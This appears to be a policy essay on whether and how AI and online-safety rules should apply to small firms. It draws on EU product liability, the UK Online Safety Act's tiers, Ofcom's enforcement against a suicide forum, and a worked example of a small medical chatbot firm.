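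Exempting a small firm from safety rules can make the firm harder to sue. Victims normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, but victims can't use this presumption if the firm was exempt from the rule. A court can still presume a defect if the firm withholds evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

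Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand isn't liable under it for money the agent loses. If a criminal used the security agent from the earlier example to shut down a hospital, the hospital couldn't claim for its losses. An injured patient could, but would have to show that the agent was defective even though it did what the attacker asked.

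For products from outside the EU, a victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, and sometimes a warehouse, distributor or online marketplace. When someone downloads a model straight from a foreign website, there may be no such company. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If the liable firm is insolvent, governments can choose to compensate victims through a special scheme.

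The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed interest in the subject to recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing. The directive may not cover accidents during testing, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has neither supplied nor put into service. The parties of the EU's governing majority disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

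### Consumer and criminal law

EU consumer law prohibits all traders, including those who work alone, from misleading customers, for example by falsely claiming that a product cures an illness. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive firms of any size. But these laws mainly protect customers, and a seller does not deceive anyone by truthfully telling criminals that its AI agent can break into hospitals.

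Criminal law protects strangers too. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime for a supplier of any size to provide a hacking tool believing that somebody is likely to use it for an offence. But prosecutors must prove what the supplier believed, so a careless seller who asks no questions is harder to convict than one who knows its buyers. Police also need foreign help to arrest a seller who lives abroad.

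General laws are therefore a reasonable backstop when an identifiable local firm injures its own customers. They are much weaker when the victims are strangers to the firm or the seller is beyond the law's reach, as in many of the worst misuses of AI.

### A short list of duties for everyone

Lawmakers can give every firm a few basic duties and reserve the expensive ones for firms that are larger or more dangerous. For AI, the basic duties might include writing down the main risks, naming a contact person, reporting serious incidents and withdrawing a product that proves dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues note that incident reports can reveal where existing regulators lack the authority to deal with a harm, so the reports would help to test the fourth premise.

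Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and websites where users share content with each other. All of them must deal with illegal content and, where relevant, content harmful to children, according to the *FAQs* (2026) published by Ofcom, the regulator. Only services with millions of British users have additional duties. Companies with worldwide revenue below £250 million also pay no fees to Ofcom, according to Wiggin's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which gives small providers relief without affecting safety.

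Even a short list is expensive when it applies to everyone. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, by the lawyer Graham Smith (2026), cites a government estimate that the Act covers 25,000 British providers, 80% of which have fewer than ten employees. The Act also applies to forums run by volunteers. In *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act*, the regulator Ofcom acknowledged that some small services thought they might have to close, and tried to reassure them.

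Some invented figures show why the list needs to be short. If full compliance costs £10,000 a year, those 20,000 tiny providers would pay a total of £200 million. If each instead fills in a risk form that costs £200, they pay £4 million. If the forms identify 200 dangerous services that must then comply in full, that adds £2 million, for a total of £6 million. The weakness is that providers of the most dangerous services have the most reason to lie on the form.

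### Moving dangerous small services up a tier

A regulator can also move a small actor into a higher tier when it proves dangerous, as the European Commission can with AI models. The British Parliament tried to allow this in the Online Safety Act, whose top tier is called Category 1. In July 2023, Woods, Perrin and Walsh warned in *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* that the toughest duties would apply only to the largest services, and not to small but harmful sites such as forums that encourage suicide.

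Baroness Morgan, a Conservative peer, won an amendment that let ministers define Category 1 by what a service lets people do, such as livestreaming, without a minimum number of users. Ministers didn't use it. Ofcom advised them in early 2024 to include only large services, and Kyle (2024), then technology secretary, put thresholds based on that advice before Parliament in December. Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act category thresholds with additional obligations were implemented by Ofcom* gives the two ways into Category 1:

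- more than 34 million British users and a system that recommends content
- more than 7 million British users, a system that recommends content and a way to forward or reshare it

Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) records a committee of MPs debating the thresholds in February 2025. Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, said that by Ofcom's estimate only 12 to 16 of the about 100,000 services the Act covers would qualify. He warned that harmful content might move to a small service because it "seeks refuge from the regulation applied to the larger services". This is the third premise of the migration argument, but Wright offered no data for it. Another MP, Kirsty Blackman, compared the forums to piercing studios, which have few customers but still need hygiene checks because the work is risky.

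The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government had no power to include small services. The Act required ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service. Wright argued that this was one factor among several, and that the amendment would otherwise be pointless. The text supports him, because a duty to consider something doesn't make it the only test. But the minister's view also has some support, because the amendment changed how the government could define the top tier without changing the tier's purpose, which was still to control content that spreads widely. A forum with a few thousand members fits that purpose poorly, however dangerous it is.

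The House of Commons approved the thresholds by 320 votes to 178, according to Beyond the Vote's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023*. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) reports that the House of Lords voted 86 to 55 for a motion regretting the omission of small, high-risk platforms, but the motion didn't block the thresholds. When Ofcom published its register of the largest services in July 2026, Category 1 included Facebook, Instagram and Reddit.

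Category 1 would probably have done little about a suicide forum. Its duties include offering adults more control over what they see, which is little use on a site whose members came for the harmful content. The duty to remove illegal material matters more, and small forums already had it. Campaigners had two better arguments: a public list naming dangerous sites could warn parents and teachers, and Category 1 duties are the only ones in the Act that protect adults from legal but harmful content.

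### What happened to the suicide forum

Ofcom investigated the forum despite its small size. In September 2024, Kyle asked Ofcom about "small but risky" services, and its chief executive, Melanie Dawes (2024), replied that the smallest services could pose a significant risk. Ofcom set up a team to supervise them. Its *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025) opened on 9 April 2025 and was its first under the Act. Campaigners link the forum to more than 130 deaths in Britain.

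In May 2026, 13 months later, Ofcom fined the forum's American provider £950,000 for breaking the duties that apply to every service. The provider missed the June payment deadline but tightened a block on British visitors, and most of them can no longer open the site without software that hides their location. In July, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had used all its legal powers. It could ask a court to order internet providers to block the site only if the site was still breaking the Act, and an unpaid fine didn't count as a breach.

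Moving the forum to Category 1 wouldn't have removed these obstacles, and the same is true of most other small services that Ofcom has fined. Griffiths (2026) told a Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Most of the small services Ofcom targeted are overseas, and some providers had deliberately registered in countries that collect little information about companies. A different size threshold wouldn't have stopped them from avoiding enforcement this way.

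Enforcement can have an effect even when fines go unpaid. The forum blocked most British visitors, and in September 2026 a pornography site introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined its provider £730,000. Ofcom wants the power to seek court orders against sites that ignore a fine, or that have blocked British users but could easily readmit them. Smith warns against giving a regulator too much discretion, because people need to be able to predict what the law requires of them. Any power to move a small actor up a tier has this drawback, since the actor can't work out its duties from a threshold alone.

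Regulators may also leave such a power unused. Wright told the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry in November that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were also slow to act on what they knew. Lawmakers could list events, such as a coroner's report that names a service, after which the regulator must make a decision by a deadline. They should also include duties in the higher tier that fit small, dangerous services. The campaign to change the Act's categories continues, and the IWF's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026) asks for all high-risk platforms to be included.

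### Duties on suppliers

When Ofcom couldn't make the forum's owner cooperate, it turned to companies that could limit access. Major search engines removed links to the site. Ofcom also told internet providers that their content filters could block suicide material. With a court order, it can cut a site off from payment services, as Turner reported for the news site DIGIT.

Lawmakers could put similar duties on the suppliers to small AI firms. They could require a company that rents out its model to investigate signs of misuse, and a host or payment firm to drop a customer when a regulator orders it to. These duties still work when the small firm is anonymous or bankrupt.

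Suppliers lose little by dropping a small customer but may face a penalty for keeping a dangerous one, so they will sometimes cut off lawful businesses. A right of appeal would help, though a start-up may run out of money while it waits. A large AI company could also use safety as an excuse to refuse service to a rival. The design fails altogether when a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer, because no supplier is providing a service it could withdraw.

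### Duties that depend on the activity or capability

A duty can apply to anyone who does something dangerous, whatever their size, as the EU's ban on nudification apps does. For example, the law could require sellers of hacking agents to check their buyers if the agent can break into a standard test network by itself. Small firms with harmless products would have no duties under such a rule, so it is fairer to them than a long list of duties for everyone.

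However, a duty based on capability requires someone to measure that capability, and a firm that fears the result may choose not to test. Tests also become outdated, and users can improve a model after it passes. Where testing is difficult, lawmakers can base the duty on what the seller advertises or what the product visibly does, which is easier to check but also easier for a firm to disguise.

### Simpler but stricter rules

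Small banks in some countries can skip complicated capital calculations if they hold more capital. An AI law could give small firms a similar option. A small seller of the security agent might avoid running full buyer checks if its agent can attack only networks that the customer has proved it owns. This would reduce the firm's paperwork while protecting the public at least as well.

This makes the product less useful, since a customer that rents its network might not be able to prove ownership. The bargain is also politically risky, because once small firms have the simple half, they have good reason to lobby against the strict half. American regulators already want to relax that half for small banks.

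### Counting affiliates and phasing duties in

If a law uses a size threshold, it should count a firm together with the companies that own it. California does this when one company controls another. The EU's definition of small firms also counts part of a large investor's size, even if the investor has no control. An investor with 10,000 staff and a 30% stake generally adds 3,000 to the firm's headcount. Counting owners and investors puts little burden on regulators, but independent start-ups may lose relief because of who invested in them. It also does nothing about a large company that outsources dangerous work to a firm it has no stake in.

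Phasing duties in reduces the incentive to stay below a threshold. If a yearly audit costs €200,000 and becomes compulsory at 50 staff, hiring the fiftieth person costs €200,000 a year on top of the salary. Suppose instead that firms with 50 to 99 staff need an audit every fourth year, those with 100 to 249 every second year, and larger firms every year. The average cost then rises in steps, from nothing to €50,000, €100,000 and €200,000 a year. Each step is smaller than the original one, but still gives firms a small incentive to stay below it.

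Lawmakers can also give a growing firm time to prepare. Ofcom, for example, publishes a list of services that are close to Category 1, which warns their providers without adding any duties. A grace period suits duties that address harms that grow with sales. It doesn't suit a duty to test an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the model once it is released.

### Public help with testing

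A government can make a safety test cheaper instead of excusing small firms from it. Suppose 500 small firms would each spend €150,000 to design and run their own tests, or €75 million in total. If a public laboratory can design a shared test for €5 million and run it for €5,000 per firm, the total is €7.5 million, or €15,000 per firm. Taxpayers might cover the full cost or only the design.

The saving depends on the firms having similar products. A shared test of medical chatbots would reveal little about a hacking agent. An understaffed laboratory would also keep firms waiting, and officials might then approve products too quickly. The law would still have to require firms to fix any problems the test reveals. Subsidies may carry a further risk, because in Kaplow's model they can keep a firm in business when it does more harm than good.

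### A 15-person firm that gives medical advice

Suppose a 15-person firm in the EU takes an open-weight model, trains it on medical questions and removes its refusals to discuss drug doses. It sells the result to 50,000 subscribers as a chatbot that tells them what illness they probably have and what to take for it.

Several existing laws apply to the firm. Since August 2026, it has had to tell users that they are talking to an AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). EU law on medical devices covers software meant for diagnosis or treatment and usually requires an outside assessment before sale, even for a small maker. Where that assessment is required, the AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply from August 2028. But whether device law applies depends on the purpose the maker states in its labels and advertising, so the firm might try to avoid it by calling the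 chatbot a source of general health information.

Product liability is an uncertain safeguard. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that wrong health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a skin reaction. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software but still doesn't treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide which rule applies when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose. Even if the injured patient wins, the firm may not have the money to pay.

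The table shows what each design would add.

| Design | What the firm would have to do | Main weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties for everyone | Write down the risks, report serious injuries and withdraw dangerous advice | Nobody has to test the chatbot before release |
| Simpler but stricter rules | Skip the full tests only if the chatbot gives no diagnoses or doses | Users may find ways to get doses anyway |
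| Duties based on activity | Test the chatbot's advice before selling it | The firm may claim to offer only general information |
| Power to move a firm up | Meet the full duties once the regulator decides that the chatbot is dangerous | People may get hurt first |
| Counting affiliates | Nothing extra, unless a larger company has a big enough stake | Ownership reveals nothing about the advice |
| Phase-in | Meet the full duties after a grace period | Early users have no protection |
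| Public help with testing | Submit the chatbot to a public laboratory and fix the faults it finds | The laboratory may have a long queue |
| Duties on suppliers | Show an app store or payment firm that it has met the other duties | The model's developer can't control downloaded copies |

Basing the duty on the activity suits this firm best, because the danger comes from giving individual medical advice. Bradford's formula can show whether testing is worth its cost. If testing prevents a serious injury to one user in 10,000 each year, and each injury costs €100,000, the yearly benefit is €10 per user. A private test costing €150,000 a year is then worthwhile above 15,000 users, so this firm should pay for it. A shared public test costing €15,000 would be worthwhile above 1,500 users.

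A firm with fewer users than that could take the simpler but stricter route and sell a chatbot that gives no diagnoses or doses. It would still have to report serious injuries, and the regulator could require the full test if reports showed that users were getting doses anyway. Relief would then depend on what the chatbot does and how many people use it, so a company with 15,000 staff could qualify on the same terms.
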